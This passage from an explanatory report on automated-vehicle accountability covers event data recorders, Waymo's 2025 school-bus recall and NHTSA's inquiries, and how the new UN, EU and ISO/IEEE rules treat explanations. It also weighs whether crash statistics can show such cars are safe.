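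Displays that explain an automated car's behaviour can affect trust, awareness and mental load differently. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, people trusted the car more when they could see its planned path, but showing the predicted paths of other road users added to their mental load. In another, labelling the parts of the scene on an augmented-reality display made people more aware of their surroundings but changed neither trust nor mental load. Extra explanations in a smartphone app had no further effect.

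*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of a highway scene and a suburban one, with either a lot or a little information from the car. The drivers chose a response, such as taking control, and then rated their confidence, comfort and trust. The amount of information, the setting and the driver's background all affected the pattern of choices. The changes were not necessarily improvements, however, and the study did not use a real driving policy whose mistakes participants could learn to anticipate. The later studies of CW-Net remain the best evidence that an explanation can improve people's predictions of what a car will do.

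An explanation is most distracting for someone who may have to act on it. At 30 metres per second, a driver who spends two seconds reading an explanation travels 60 metres. A robotaxi passenger, who cannot take the wheel, can read the same explanation at leisure. Koo's results suggest giving the driver a short spoken reason, though the full sentence produced the safest driving despite annoying people. The length of the explanation matters less if the reason is false, because a driver who believes it will expect the wrong thing at the next junction.

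### What an event data recorder stores

The car's display has usually gone blank by the time an investigator arrives, so the investigator has to work from what the car recorded. Most modern cars contain an event data recorder, a small memory usually housed in the airbag controller. US rules (49 CFR Part 563) do not require carmakers to fit one, but they specify what it must store if they do.

The recorder saves its data when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. The required data include:

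- the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, for the five seconds before the crash
- the change in speed during the impact
- whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the airbags fired

The rules long required only two readings a second before the crash, so an investigator had about ten readings of each quantity. A rule NHTSA adopted in December 2024 lengthens the record to 20 seconds at ten readings a second in later cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) contains comparable requirements for countries that approve vehicles under United Nations rules. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on vehicle standards.)

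These data suit a car with a human driver. They helped NHTSA conclude that many Toyota drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. When software is driving, the same record might show that the car was travelling at 17 metres per second with the brake off, but not whether the software or a person was in control, or what the software had detected.

### What the automated-driving recorder adds

UN Regulation 157 requires a data storage system for automated driving in cars with automated lane keeping, a function that drives on motorways while the person behind the wheel stays ready to take over. According to the UN description quoted in Doherty (2021), the storage system's purpose includes establishing the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver.

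The system stores an entry, with the date, the time and the software version, whenever one of a list of events occurs. Among them are switching the function on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting or ending an emergency manoeuvre, detecting a collision, and a serious failure. It must have room for 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use. For a crash, the entries might look like this, with invented times:

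| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14:05 | System switched on |
| 08:31:40 | Emergency manoeuvre starts |
| 08:31:41 | Collision detected |

An investigator can learn from this that the software was in control, that it had not asked the driver to take over, and that it reacted about a second before the impact. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the recorder to an aircraft's black box and describes how investigators could use it to check whether a system followed the correct procedure. The entries required by Regulation 157 allow little more than that, because they do not include the objects the car detected, the path it planned or the camera images. Their times need to be accurate only to within a second, but the labels in the Tempe crash sometimes changed within a tenth of a second. Investigators know of those changes only through Uber's far more detailed logs.

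To run a counterfactual test on a learned policy, an investigator needs the recorded inputs, the exact weights, and any values the network carried over from earlier frames. Storage is a minor obstacle. Twenty seconds of uncompressed images from eight two-megapixel cameras, at ten frames a second and three bytes a pixel, take up 9.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Privacy and trade secrets are harder problems, because the images show other people and the weights are among a company's most valuable property.

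The technical requirements are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the UN working group has moved its guidance on these systems into an annex of a newer regulation on automated driving. It plans further work on ordinary event data recorders for March 2027 and November 2028.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

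In November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had developed a software fix. By then Waymo had nearly finished or just finished installing one, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's account of the cause appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and has four steps:

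1. Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

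This is an explanation in the same sense as the one for Honda's phantom braking, because it supports counterfactuals. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the features for priority vehicles were older, so without the new prediction method the cars would have stayed put. The remedy changes the last step so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is like reordering the rules in a rulebook, and Waymo could do it without repairing the predictions.

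Like Honda's explanation, Waymo's identifies only an intermediate step. It leaves out what Waymo changed in the prediction method and why a stopped school bus led to the wrong result. Waymo has described a trained component that forecasts other road users' behaviour. If that is the component it changed, the engineers may be unable to explain why it produced those forecasts, as in Tempe, where nobody established why the classifier kept changing its label. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on the recall form empty and gave its causal account under the description of the defect instead.

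In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to supply video of each incident alongside synchronised pictures of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation. Where the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced the decision. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

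Such pictures could show that, on a particular afternoon in Austin, the software predicted that the bus would pull away, which would be much more useful than a general sentence about priority vehicles. But like UniAD's readable outputs, they may show a prediction that differs from the information the planner used. Waymo could check this by replaying the incident with the older prediction method and seeing whether the car stayed where it was. In its letter, NHTSA asks for any simulations Waymo has run but does not specify this one.

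### After the fix

Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025. It believed that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the update.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

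The exchange gives this event an easily understood cause, different from the one in the recall report. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not help if the car received a wrong answer about whether the bus was loading. But the NTSB's preliminary account does not establish why the assistant answered "No", or whether the car would have waited if nobody had answered. The board had not determined the probable cause when it published the account in March 2026.

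In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

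The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and roughly 40 school weeks followed before the query. If 60 of 100 incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds, from 4.4 to 1.5, even though most incidents came afterwards. If 82 came after the fix, the rate would have been almost unchanged. These cases can't be told apart from the public record, and the comparison also depends on the size of the fleet and the number of buses it met.

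Even a large drop would leave incidents that the recall report doesn't explain. Waymo's account may be correct but incomplete, as the January event shows. An investigator who assumed that it explained every failure would stop looking too soon.

Other recalls come with less explanation. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall describes the behaviour and its danger, and notes that the remedy was still under development. In the meantime, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. A company can reduce the risk by keeping cars away from floods before it knows how to correct the driving.

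### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were due to take effect about a month later. They come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It becomes binding in those countries only when their governments write it into national law.

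Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how it performs in use. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human and must store safety-relevant data. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied on these processes more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

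The central document is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. One claim in it might be that the car stays still for a school bus with its stop arm out. The argument might be that engineers have covered every common layout of road and bus, and the evidence might be 10,000 simulated encounters, some track tests and the record from public roads.

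A safety case explains why people should expect the car to behave well, but it need not explain why the car did something on a particular day. The school-bus fault shows how quickly a safety case can go out of date. If Waymo had claimed that its July 2025 software handled school buses properly, the claim might have been true, but a change to another part of the system would have made it false by September. Monitoring is supposed to catch such changes, and in Waymo's case it partly did. The company dates the first known event to 22 September from its own monitoring, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

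China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026. It will apply to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### European law and the voluntary standards

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including automatic logs and enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars because Article 2 leaves vehicles to type-approval law, but other articles require the Commission to take them into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

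The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions that affect them. That right covers a separate list of uses, which includes hiring and credit but not driving. A person hit by a self-driving car therefore has no such right under the Act, although a court could still order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, and addresses issues that traditional software didn't raise, such as whether the training data cover the situations a car will meet. Developers who follow it produce a safety case for the AI component, called an assurance argument. They may use heat maps or similar methods as evidence, but the specification does not require a car to explain its decisions.

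IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Honesty and relevance to causes together amount to faithfulness. The standard sets levels from 0 to 5 for each group of people. For users, a manual may be enough for level 1. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. At this level, a car's owner could ask whether it would have stopped if the pedestrian had not been there. The standard does not require manufacturers to aim for level 4.

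| | Records | Safety case | Explanation of one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Yes, if the car has a recorder | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, as a list of events | Audit of the safety design | No |
| UN Regulation 185 and its global version | Yes | Yes | Not among the main requirements |
| EU AI Act | Only through vehicle law | Only through vehicle law | The right does not cover driving |
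| ISO/PAS 8800 | Development evidence | Yes, for the AI component | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, for investigators | Evidence for certifiers | Yes, at higher levels, but voluntary |
| NHTSA's letter to Waymo | Video and planning data | No | Yes, for each incident |

The strongest demand for explanations in this list came from NHTSA, which asked Waymo why its cars had moved. NHTSA used its ordinary powers to investigate defects and did not need a law about explainable AI. But it asked after the incidents, and Waymo had designed its system and chosen what to record without knowing what NHTSA would ask.

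### Whether crash statistics are enough

The lack of a general duty to explain is defensible if statistics can establish that a car is safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and patients were right to take it in the meantime. On this view, a regulator should compare how often automated cars and human drivers hurt people. If automated cars do so much less often, holding them back until someone can explain them would lead to more deaths. Explanations can also mislead, as when Kaufman's participants lost confidence in a car that was driving just as well as before.

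The strength of this argument depends on how common the harm is. Suppose human drivers cause one injury every million miles, an invented figure. The Waymo fleet drove about 18 million miles during the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, so a fleet that drove like humans would cause about 18 injuries in that time. The chance that it would cause four or fewer is less than 1 in 10,000. If the Waymo fleet caused only four, statistics could therefore show within weeks that the release causes fewer injuries of this common kind than human drivers do.

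Deaths are much rarer. US drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. To show that its rate is below 1.2 per 100 million, the fleet needs

n = 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a single death. At two million miles a week, that takes 125 weeks. In nine weeks, even software five times as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths.

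Unlike aspirin, driving software changes with each release. Companies can reasonably carry over some evidence from earlier versions, since most of the code and much of the behaviour stay the same. How much depends on which parts changed and what those parts affect. Even experienced engineers can easily misjudge these causal effects, as Waymo's August release shows.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it caused no collisions. Waymo detected it from a more specific count, which showed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often. Its engineers then looked for the reason so that they could work out what to change. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as five did in Austin that January morning, and Waymo's Safety Board reviewed such figures before deciding on the recall. A favourable comparison with human drivers would be a reason to keep the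 cars on the road, but it would not help engineers repair the fault.

A fleet's injury rate doesn't show what caused a particular injury. Even if automated cars cause a tenth as many serious injuries as human drivers do, the family of someone they injure still needs to know whether a sensor, the planner or a remote assistant was at fault.

If lawmakers required cars to produce a sentence explaining every action, manufacturers could comply with plausible text, and most drivers couldn't tell it from an accurate explanation. Investigators would gain more from a duty on manufacturers to keep the sensor data and the exact software version after a serious incident, and to rerun the policy on altered inputs that the investigator chooses. The new UN rules already require cars to store safety-relevant data, and the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January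 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the amendments require only a list of events, investigators will be able to establish when a car braked but will depend on the manufacturer to find out why.
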